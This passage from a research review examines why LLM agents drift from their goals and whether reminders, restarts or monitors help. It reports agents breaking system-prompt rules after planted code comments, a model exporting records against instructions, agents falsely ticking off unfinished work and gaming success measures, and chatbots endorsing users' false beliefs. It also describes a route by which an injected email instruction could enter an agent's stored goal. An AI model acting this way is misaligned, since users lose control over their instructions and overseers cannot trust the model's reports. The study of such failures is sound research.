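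Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. For each model, they compared drift in the two experiments across five lengths of history. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, but with five points a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Copying gibberish is also rather different from continuing a coherent investment strategy.

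The handover experiments are stronger evidence for pattern-matching. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not drift when they worked from the beginning, but they did when given a history of another model drifting. However, they also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong shares, which would take effort to sort out whether or not they were pattern-matching. In an earlier, similar test with the older models, Arike and colleagues erased the history at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio as it was. The length of the profit phase then made almost no difference to drift. The drift seems to come more from the record of past behaviour than from the state of the portfolio.

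In the test of reasoning, the best and worst models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, each continued from the other's profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's profit phase than after its own. Sonnet's purchases showed drift for the first time after GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Sonnet's written reasoning may have helped keep a model on its goal, for example by restating the goal. However, most of these differences were also not statistically significant, and Sonnet remained far better than GPT-4o mini with either history.

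Many of the agents that Menon and colleagues tested named the right goal and still failed to act on it, so poor reasoning about the goal can't fully explain drift. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't predict resistance to drift very well either. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B, the next most obedient model, drifted readily in other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen.

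### Does attention to the instructions run out?

A common claim is that drift is inevitable in a long context because the model's attention gets spread too thin. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model gives every token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into shares:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j

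The attention shares add up to 1, so every new token reduces the shares of the others. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens in a context of 80,000. If all tokens score equally, the instructions get 1,000 ÷ 80,000, or 1.25% of the attention. But if the model gives each instruction token 100 times the weight of each remaining token, the instructions get 100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 79,000), or about 56%.

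A weight of 100 requires a score only 4.6 points higher, because weight grows exponentially with score. If the context grows tenfold, to 800,000 tokens, the instructions' share falls to about 11%. Raising their score by another 2.3 points brings their share back to 56%. A model can therefore offset dilution by scoring its instructions highly enough. Actual models have many layers and many sets of attention scores, so this calculation only illustrates the principle and does not predict any model's behaviour.

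*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) argues mathematically that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, a prompt's influence on the model's internal state must eventually shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text that follows. In small trained models, Xiang found that this influence fell by a factor of about 3.5 to 5 when the text after the prompt became ten times longer.

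This does not show that a working agent must forget its goal. Xiang acknowledges that the theoretical limit is too loose to be informative at the lengths measured, which were about 2,000 tokens at most. Adding attention to the prompt removed or even reversed the forgetting. The text after each prompt was also an unrelated encyclopedia passage, so the model had little need to attend to the prompt, whereas an agent's work keeps referring back to its task.

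How much attention spreads out also depends on the model's architecture. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared several designs and found that attention spread out much more in a model with ordinary full attention than in two of the alternatives. Scaling the attention scores in proportion to the logarithm of the context's length, the kind of correction the sum above implies, cut this spreading by about half and largely restored the model's ability to find information in 32,000 tokens.

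The content of the context may matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence giving the "secret code" of a river in a longer text, then asked a small model for the code. Padding the text to up to 32,000 tokens with random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence left accuracy at 96% or higher. When Liu filled the same space with sentences giving codes for many things, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

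Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models that Liu tested were right at least 97% of the time without any such sentences, and 25 to 52% of the time with at least one. The calculation above shows how this could happen. If 5,000 tokens of conflicting text also receive a weight of 100, the instructions' share drops from 56% to about 15%, even though the context has not grown.

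Liu also measured attention directly. The share of attention that stayed on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly a model did, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. The models were tiny, the task was only to retrieve a fact, and the study did not alter attention to see whether the answers changed. Still, the results fit what *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports about Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, but the breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

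Liu's results also limit what the distance test by Arike and colleagues can establish. The test used one token repeated thousands of times as filler, which hardly competes with an instruction about emissions for the model's attention. A real profit phase is full of text about maximising profit, which does compete for attention. The test is therefore evidence against distance as a cause of drift, but not against competition for attention, which may be part of why models copy earlier behaviour.

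### Do errors lead to more errors?

An agent's own mistakes can also become a pattern that it continues. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task continued.

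To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

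Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, got worse as the history contained more errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from the context reduced the problem.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that the models may have handled each turn more independently because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet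 4 completed 432, while large models that answered without reasoning completed no more than six.

Self-conditioning differs from goal drift because a model that makes addition errors is still working on its assigned task. But the two may share a cause, the tendency to continue what is already in the context. If so, reasoning models should resist both, and in the trading experiments they generally did, though not completely.

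*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a clear example of a model continuing an error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to number each record it processed. In one of the model's answers, Serval replaced the number with one that was ten too high. The model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it, although it could in principle have recounted the records. When a reminder of the exact correct number preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. Serval cautions that more than one mechanism could produce this behaviour.

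It is harder to show that errors cause more errors in ordinary agent work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of SWE-agent, a programming agent that used GPT-4. Its code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed attempt. The gap could mean that failure makes the agent worse, or that difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later.

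Mistakes can also spread without any change in how the agent behaves. If an agent records a wrong figure at step 3, a calculation that uses it at step 10 will be wrong however carefully the agent works. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify the mistakes in failed runs. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, and the rest followed from earlier ones. By the last third, 39% were new. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their own mistake in only about one run in seven.

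Recovering from one error can even help an agent recover from similar ones later. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error in a task recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. These agents had a useful example in their context of what went wrong and what fixed it.

Tests with newer models also suggest that hiding past errors can backfire. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents that had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They edited the history, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the model taking over got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of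 the same length.

In another version, they rewrote the history so that the previous agent appeared to have entered the right value, although the wrong one was still saved. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The rewritten history hid work that still needed doing. If errors in the context simply caused more errors, removing one should have helped. The note and the rewritten history also differed in other ways, such as who appeared to have written them, so the comparison doesn't isolate honesty as the cause. But it does show that an agent can use a visible mistake as evidence of what still needs doing, though the mistake can also set a bad example.

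### When the goal conflicts with learned values

Some drift begins with a goal that the model was already inclined to resist. Arike and colleagues found, while designing their trading simulation, that blunt demands to abandon the goal were less effective than appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. An email explaining how higher returns would help a pension fund was effective at pulling an agent away from its goal of cutting emissions.

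Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with programming agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent worked through 12 tasks in a small project under a rule in its system prompt. One rule required it to pass on user records without anonymising them, under an authorised data agreement, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them all. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. Software checked whether the agent followed the rule in each task.

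The agents broke rules much more readily to protect privacy than to keep full data. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule against anonymising when there were no comments, but almost always broke it when there were. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule, even when there were comments in favour of keeping the full data. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy. In another project, the agents had to save time by reusing an earlier login check before sensitive operations. Under pressure from comments about security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it broke it in all ten runs.

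The direction of drift depends on the model. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when given comments that anonymising would make the data less useful, and it openly reported to the user that it had exported the records "without anonymization". A model's learned values can therefore help it keep some goals but cause it to drift from others.

Saebo and colleagues also found violations that may not be drift. One rule required agents to write passwords directly into the code, which is bad practice but convenient for testing. GPT-5 mini and Grok broke it increasingly often even without any comments. But another model searched the transcripts for deliberate violations and found none, so the agents may have just failed to apply the rule correctly.

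Whether an agent should follow such rules is debatable. A human engineer who found a legal notice about leaking personal data would probably stop and ask. Refusing a task did not count as a violation in this experiment, so every violation came from an agent that wrote code against the rule. This is a problem even when the agent's values are good, because anyone who can add a comment to the code could use a fake security warning to override the user's instructions. The projects were small and each rule forced a choice between two extremes, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in real work.

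### From balancing to maximising

Many real tasks have several aims that an agent must balance, such as finishing quickly while keeping costs down. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found in *BioBlue* that models can balance their aims at first and then start maximising one of them. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in simple simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs per model. The system prompt explained the aims, and the full history stayed in the context, which never came close to filling up.

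In one simulation, the agent had to keep two levels close to their targets. Both levels changed at random, and at each step the agent could add to either one or do nothing. It scored a point for every unit it added, but lost ten points for every unit a level was too far from its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second level, which was 227 units too high by the end of the run.

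In a much more extreme run, GPT-4o mini began adding to the second level in growing amounts of 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units, and by the 99th step it was adding 325 at a time. The level was then almost 11,000 units above its target. On that step, the model gained 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess. Its score was also terrible, so it wasn't gaming the measure. Both models could usually keep a single level near its target, so they understood the basic idea.

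The same thing happened when a model had to divide ten units between two totals at each step, and balanced growth gave the best results. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with splits such as three and seven or six and four. By the 11th step it was giving all ten units to the first total, and it kept doing so until the run ended. A prompt hint about the need for balance improved performance, but some runs still failed in this way.

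Pattern-matching could explain much of this. An agent that has just added 20, 25 and 30 units can continue the sequence without considering whether the level is already too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may leave models with a general habit of maximising, or that developers add up the rewards for different aims during training, which can make it acceptable to neglect one aim entirely. They did not test these explanations against each other. Both models were small, dated from 2024 and were not reasoning models, so the experiment shows one way agents can lose a balanced goal but not how often current agents do.

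## Do regular goal reminders keep an agent on course?

There is little evidence that regular goal reminders keep current agents on course, though developers already use them in several ways and a short reminder adds little text. If agents lose their goals because of what builds up in their context, restating the goal is an obvious remedy. Reminders should help most when the text of the goal has dropped out of the context or other text has buried it. But they don't remove a misleading history, and they can do harm if the user has changed the goal and the reminder still gives the old one.

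### How scaffolds restate a goal

The simplest design sends the agent a reminder at fixed intervals. Vstorm's *Periodic Task Reminders* describes a library for building agents that, by default, sends the first reminder at turn 5 and another every 10 turns after that, where a turn is one call to the model. The reminders are meant to stop an agent from getting absorbed in a sub-problem. Each one quotes the user's first message and includes instructions to check that the next action advances that goal, or to give the final answer if the goal is already met.

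The library quotes at most 400 characters of that first message, or about 70 words. The reminder therefore omits the end of a longer request, which may be where the user wrote "don't delete anything until I approve". It can keep the task and lose its conditions, as compaction summaries tend to do.

Another option is to add the goal to every call. Pydantic's *System Reminders* describes a tool that does this by placing the user's first request at the end of the prompt, without saving it to the history. The model always sees one fresh copy, and old copies don't pile up. This pseudocode combines Vstorm's schedule with Pydantic's placement:

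```
turn = 0
repeat:
    turn = turn + 1
    prompt = system_prompt + history
    if turn >= 5 and (turn - 5) mod 10 == 0:
        prompt = prompt + reminder(goal)    # for this call only
    reply = model(prompt)
    history = history + reply
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    history = history + run_tool(reply)
```

The goal has its own variable here, so compaction can shorten the history without touching it.

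The effect of a reminder may also depend on whether it is sent as a user message or a system message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes a programming agent called OpenDev, reports that models complied noticeably more often with reminders sent as user messages. This is surprising, since models are supposed to give system messages priority. A recent user message may look more like a request to act on now.

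A to-do list restates the goal as a set of steps. The agent writes the list and updates it while working, and the scaffold can use the list to check whether the agent has finished. OpenDev sends a reminder when an agent declares a task complete with an item on the list still open. After a limited number of reminders, it lets the agent finish anyway.

A to-do list gives the agent a next step, which a quotation of the original request does not. But the agent writes the list itself, so it can add tasks that weren't requested. If an agent porting a program adds "redesign the module system", rereading the list will reinforce the drift. The agent can also tick off work that it hasn't done.

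A record of an agent's past work is more useful when something outside the agent also checks its progress. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, an older model, on 36 tasks in which a verifier counted the agent's valid submissions. With a duplicate filter and a memory of the pages it had searched, the agent succeeded 44.4% of the time. Success rose to 72.2% when the scaffold also tracked progress in line with the verifier and submitted items the agent had already seen.

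Another approach is to store the goal in a file that the scaffold rereads after compaction. According to Anthropic's guide to its programming agent, Claude Code, the agent then rereads up to five of the files that Claude has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, the agent restores only its path.

Five recently edited source files could easily displace a goal file that the user wrote at the start and nobody has changed since. Anthropic advises users to put rules that must survive compaction in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Rules that apply only to certain folders do not reload automatically, because they enter the message history, which compaction summarises.

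OpenAI's Codex stores the goal separately from the conversation. *Using Goals in Codex* explains that when Codex finishes a turn without meeting the goal, and no user message is waiting, it can prompt itself to continue. Codex must compare the goal with evidence, such as test results, before marking it complete. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, observed that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that Codex adds at the end of a turn.

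A turn in Codex lasts until the model stops calling tools, so it can include hundreds of actions. Prompts at the end of a turn mainly keep the agent from stopping too early, and do much less for an agent that drifts from its goal mid-turn. They can also fail after compaction, when an agent needs them most. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a known problem in which Codex may drop the prompts at that point, so the agent forgets its objective.

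The wording of a stored goal matters because the agent will return to it many times. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of a Codex goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion. Its example of a weak goal is "Improve performance". The stronger version gives a response time, the benchmark that measures it and the tests that must still pass.

Some scaffolds use another model for the final check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, found that OpenHands can have a language model judge each finished run and then either prompt the agent again or stop.

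The most drastic way to restate a goal is to restart the agent. In one version, which developers call the Ralph loop, the scaffold repeatedly starts a new agent with an empty context and the same prompt, and each new agent continues from the files and notes that earlier agents left behind.

Anthropic used restarts in a scaffold for building whole applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to wrap up its work early when it believed it was near its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction wasn't enough to fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Instead, Anthropic had one agent break the specification into a list of tasks (a file called feature_list.json, according to the developer conference AI Engineer). Other agents then built one feature at a time and left notes for the next session.

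Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. A reminder schedule tuned for an earlier model could go out of date in the same way.

### What reminders cost

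Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 turns and gets a reminder every 10 turns, or 100 reminders in total. If each reminder is 50 tokens long, they add 5,000 tokens. Repeating a 2,000-token system prompt on the same schedule adds 200,000.

The total amount of processing also depends on whether the scaffold saves each reminder. An agent like Codex sends its whole history with every call, so the model processes a saved reminder again on every later turn. Assuming no compaction, a reminder saved at turn 10 appears in 991 calls, one saved at turn 990 appears in 11, and all 100 saved reminders together appear 49,600 times over the run.

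| Reminder tokens over 1,000 turns | 50-token reminder | 2,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 turns, not saved | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Every turn, not saved | 50,000 | 2 million |
| Every 10 turns, saved in the history | 2.5 million | 99 million |

If the agent's context averages 100,000 tokens, the run processes 100 million tokens even without reminders. Keeping the 50-token reminders in the context adds only about 2.5% to that, but keeping the repeated system prompts would nearly double it.

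A reminder's position can affect the amount of computation more than its length does. Model providers can cache the processed form of a prompt's unchanged beginning, so they don't have to process a long history from scratch each time. A reminder at the end leaves this cache intact. If the scaffold inserts it into the system prompt instead, the model has to process everything after it again. With a 100,000-token context, 100 such insertions would mean reprocessing about 10 million tokens to deliver 5,000 tokens of reminders. Pydantic puts reminders at the end mainly to avoid this.

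A scaffold can also have a model write each reminder from the recent history. The reminder can then reflect the agent's progress, but the model writing it might get the goal wrong too. Pydantic warns that its version makes an extra model call every turn unless the developer limits these calls.

Long reminders also take up space in the context window. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, shows that a larger window can improve an agent's score. On 42 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000. The repeated system prompts in the example above would alone fill the smaller window.

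Longer reminders are not necessarily better. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested an agent that saw everything in its stored memory at every step. That agent did better than one without the memory, but scored 2.8 points lower on average than one that saw only the items relevant to its next decision.

### A theory of drift and reminders

Repeating instructions predates today's agents. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that chatbots based on LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. They repeated the system prompt as a baseline for their own method, which directly increases the model's attention to the prompt. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and were holding conversations rather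 than carrying out tasks.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed a theory of how reminders affect drift. They measured how far a model's predictions were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the user's original goal. At turn t, the divergence is

D_t = sum of q_t(y) × log(q_t(y) ÷ p_t(y)) over all possible outputs y

Here q_t(y) and p_t(y) are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference model, respectively, give to an output y. If the two models agree completely, the divergence is zero. If the tested model gives two words 50% each and the reference model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

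Their theory describes how this number changes from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The function g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η_t is random noise of at most size ε, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, the divergence will settle around an equilibrium, D\*. Suppose the equilibrium is 10 and each turn closes half of the gap. A divergence of 16 would then fall to 13, 11.5 and 10.75 over the next three turns. A reminder that subtracted one more point each turn would lower the equilibrium to 8.

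On this view, drift levels off, and reminders lower the level where it settles. Dongre and colleagues tested this idea on LLaMA 3.1 8B, LLaMA 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one experiment, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The conversation lasted eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6.

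The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The tested models played the customers, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence did not keep growing without reminders, but its average was 6 to 12% lower with reminders at turns 4 and 7. Another model, o1, rated how well the customers' messages fitted their goals and characters. Its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 without reminders to 3.3–3.4 with them.

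To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes in divergence:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t

The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, the point where the expected change is zero. For LLaMA 3.1 8B it fell from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them. These figures probably come from the rewriting experiment, since the τ-bench divergences averaged only six or seven. For the larger LLaMA model the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues say that it shifted downward consistently.

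The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is weak evidence for the theory. Eight turns give only seven changes, and the published rank correlations are consistent with fits to seven points. In a series this short, a random walk can easily produce the negative slope that the researchers interpret as a restoring force. Suppose a number starts at zero and makes two random moves, each up or down by one. If we fit a line to each change against the value before it, the slope is 0 when the moves go the same way and −2 when they go opposite ways. The average slope is −1, although nothing is pulling the number back.

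The slopes in the study range from about −0.96 to −2.44. Independent fluctuations around a fixed average would also produce a slope near −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a more ordinary one. If the divergence fluctuates this way, the theory adds little to a simple comparison of averages.

The slope behind the 17.6 figure is even harder to reconcile with the theory, because it implies that divergence swings further and further from 17.6 instead of settling there. With a slope of −2.44, a divergence one point above the equilibrium would be followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one 2.09 points above it.

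Dongre and colleagues also give a limit on how far the divergence can be from its equilibrium:

|D_t − D\*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D\*| + (ε − δ̄) ÷ (1 − λ)

λ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each turn, and δ̄ is the average effect of reminders. When reminders outweigh the noise ε, the last term becomes negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting gap of 8, the formula requires the gap after three turns to be at most −1, which is impossible because a gap can't be negative. The researchers call the result illustrative, but it fails in the case they use to explain why reminders work.

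The formula can be corrected. A steady reminder effect would lower the equilibrium by δ̄ ÷ (1 − λ), and noise would move the divergence no more than about ε ÷ (1 − λ) from the new level. But this assumes that reminders have an effect at every turn, and each experiment used two reminders.

The simple comparison of averages still holds despite these problems. In short conversations, reminders brought small models somewhat closer to GPT-4.1 and improved their ratings. This is little evidence of how reminders would affect a software agent on its 800th turn, especially since the τ-bench models were playing users. Divergence is also an imperfect measure of drift, because it increases with differences in style and would increase if a model found a better approach than GPT-4.1's.

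### Tests on newer models

No known controlled test has measured a 2026 frontier agent's drift with and without goal reminders at fixed intervals. The closest comparison is in *EdgeBench*, which tested two other ways of keeping a goal active. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each worked for 12 hours on 14 tasks, such as rewriting a version-control program in another language.

In the ordinary setup, the agent worked in a single session, and the scaffold stopped it from quitting early. In goal mode, the scaffold also prompted the agent to write down a goal at the start, keep it active and mark it complete only after checking the work. In the Ralph loop, a new agent took over the same files at least every two hours and read a progress file, to which the scaffold added feedback from the task's judge.

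| Average score on 14 tasks | Ordinary setup | Goal mode | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

For GPT-5.5, the differences are negligible. Goal mode scored higher than the ordinary setup on seven tasks, lower on six and the same on one. GPT-5.4 gained more, but two tasks accounted for over four-fifths of its improvement in goal mode, and one of those two results comes from only two runs. Averages for individual tasks also rose and fell sharply between setups. On one task, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 in the ordinary setup, 54.2 in goal mode and zero in the Ralph loop.

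The stronger model may have needed less help staying on its goal. However, the scores measure the quality of the work, not whether the agent stayed on its goal. Goal mode also combines several changes, and the check before completion could help even if the agent never strays from its goal.

A small pilot raises a different doubt, about whether repetition adds anything to a single clear instruction. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied chatbots talking to simulated users who held unsupported beliefs. Each of the nine simulated users had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic messages to keep the chatbot grounded, one with a single safety instruction, and one with neither. Language models rated how strongly the chatbot endorsed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

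Periodic grounding lowered the rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73), but differed from the single instruction by only 0.03 points (interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher). With only nine personas, the pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition. It also measured agreement with false beliefs, not goal drift in an agent. Still, it shows why a test of reminders needs a comparison where the model gets the same instruction once.

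There is some evidence that more specific reminders help. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B on 200 programming tasks, once with short reminders tied to what its tools had just returned and once without. The reminders reduced all four types of error the researchers counted, such as failing to respond to an error message or changing code without evidence that it was relevant. The necessary information was often already in the context, so drawing attention to it helped. But the model was small, and the reminders pointed out a particular problem instead of repeating the user's goal.

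A direct test would compare the same agent on the same long tasks with no reminder, with a reminder of the goal, and with a neutral message of the same length. The neutral message is necessary because any interruption might prompt a model to reconsider its plan. The trading simulation of Menon and colleagues would be a good setting, since newer models fail there after inheriting another model's drift from the goal.

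### Which causes of drift can a reminder address?

Reminders are best suited to cases where the goal has disappeared from the context. In the inbox simulation by Wang and colleagues, for example, compaction dropped the instruction to wait. A scaffold could store such an instruction separately and restore it after every compaction, although the agent might still disobey it.

A reminder can also help when the goal is still in the context but competes with a lot of other text. It repeats the goal just before the model chooses its next action, which makes the goal more prominent but doesn't remove the competing text.

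Reminders have a serious limitation if the agent is pattern-matching on its earlier actions. If it has made 30 quarters of trades for the wrong goal, a reminder adds one sentence in favour of the right goal, but the record of trades remains as a long example of how to behave. Some agents that Menon and colleagues tested could already name the goal, so repeating it would give them little new information.

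A more specific reminder may work better. In Serval's record-numbering test, a message with the correct number put the model back on track every time. A reminder for the trading agent could likewise list the shares it still has to sell. The scaffold would need a reliable way to work out that list, which is much easier for a share portfolio than for a large program.

The content of the original instruction matters too. Arike and colleagues' firmer prompt told the agent to ignore the competing goal. If a user hasn't said how to handle such a conflict, repeating the request doesn't supply that instruction.

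Restarting with a clean context removes the misleading history, which in the trading simulation seemed to matter more than the leftover shares. Of the methods developers use, a restart therefore addresses pattern-matching most directly.

However, restarting an agent also makes it lose what it has learned. *EdgeBench* measured this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. A continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1. Restarts that keep the files and notes should lose much less, and GPT-5.5 did about as well in the Ralph loop as in a continuous session.

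A restart also leaves the results of earlier drift in the files. If an agent has half redesigned a program it was supposed to translate, its replacement may assume that the redesign was the plan. The original prompt helps, and so would a note saying that the redesign was a mistake, like the truthful notes that Pakhomov and colleagues tested.

Reminders help less when an agent knows its goal but lacks a skill it needs, or has learned values that conflict with the goal. A reminder that repeats a measure of success instead of the purpose behind it could even encourage the agent to game the measure.

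### When the reminder is out of date

Reminders can also push an agent toward a goal the user has abandoned. Vstorm and Pydantic both offer reminders that quote the first user message. If a user asks for a port to Rust but switches to C++ at turn 400 of a 1,000-turn run, the agent would receive 60 more reminders to use Rust on Vstorm's default schedule.

Such changes are normal in long tasks. OpenAI tells Codex users they can send messages to adjust the constraints after a goal has started, for example to require a particular library. The scaffold then has to update the stored goal, or the agent will receive conflicting instructions.

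Models have trouble with changing requests even without outdated reminders. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure this. It turns tasks with known answers, such as programming and maths problems, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, for example by switching from one programming language to another. The task's original grader then marks the answer against the final version of the request.

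The researchers call failures on these tasks intent drift. It begins with a real change of goal, unlike goal drift, and the model may be following an old version too closely. Repeating the original goal may therefore reduce goal drift but make intent drift worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its mean score fell from 0.476 on the easy level to 0.419 and then 0.384 as the number of superseded and withdrawn requests increased. The harder conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns instead of 13, so this comparison alone can't show that the outdated requests caused the decline.

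A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks helps rule out conversation length as the cause of the lower scores. The model scored 0.778 when it received the final request in a single message, and 0.734 when it received the same request at the start of a long conversation in which nothing changed. When the conversation had the same number of turns but included the changes, the model scored 0.469.

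Stronger models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59% of these tasks when it received the final request directly, but only 18% when it had to work out the request from the hardest conversations. All eight models in the comparison showed a large drop.

Ordinary compaction did not reliably help. In another test with Qwen3.5-122B, two scaffolds that shortened the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the full conversation. A summary can keep both the old requirement and the new one without showing which still applies.

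Zhang and colleagues therefore built StateForge, a scaffold that keeps an explicit record of the current request. After each user message, a model updates the record, removing anything the user has replaced or withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The scaffold then puts the record near the end of the prompt, so it acts as a reminder that changes with the goal.

This raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.030 to 0.171). A perfectly accurate record raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 that the model scored without the confusing history of outdated requests.

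The elaborate format may not be necessary. In a follow-up test that gave each method the same number of model calls and tokens, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. The benefit seems to come from working out and restating the current request, and there is no clear evidence that one way of recording it works better than another.

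Restating the current request also helped in a live test, where an agent used tools to handle tasks such as food deliveries and travel bookings. The agent scored 0.697 when the user stated the final request from the start, and 0.594 when the request changed along the way. When the user restated the final request at the end of the conversation, the score rose to 0.720. The agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three cases, so the higher score came from getting more of each task right.

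An automatic record is risky because the model that updates it can make mistakes. StateForge scored 0.156 when a two-billion-parameter model kept the record and 0.428 when a 122-billion-parameter model did. The score with the smaller model was far below the 0.367 from the earlier test with no record. A nine-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest one, so keeping the record doesn't require a frontier model.

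A scaffold could show the user each proposed change to the stored goal before using it in reminders. Otherwise, an instruction in an email the agent reads could end up in the stored goal, and the scaffold would then repeat it to the agent as if it were the user's goal.

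## Is it better to intervene only when the agent starts to drift?

Intervening only at signs of drift means fewer interruptions, but nobody has shown that it keeps agents on course better than checking them often. The content of a correction seems to matter more than its timing. An intervention can also make an agent fail a task it would have finished, so even a monitor that detects problems well can make results worse.

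Reminders on a fixed schedule, such as every ten turns, interrupt an agent that is working well and may reach a drifting agent nine turns late. Alternatively, a second model can monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This monitor has to choose both when to intervene and what to tell the agent.

### How a steering agent works

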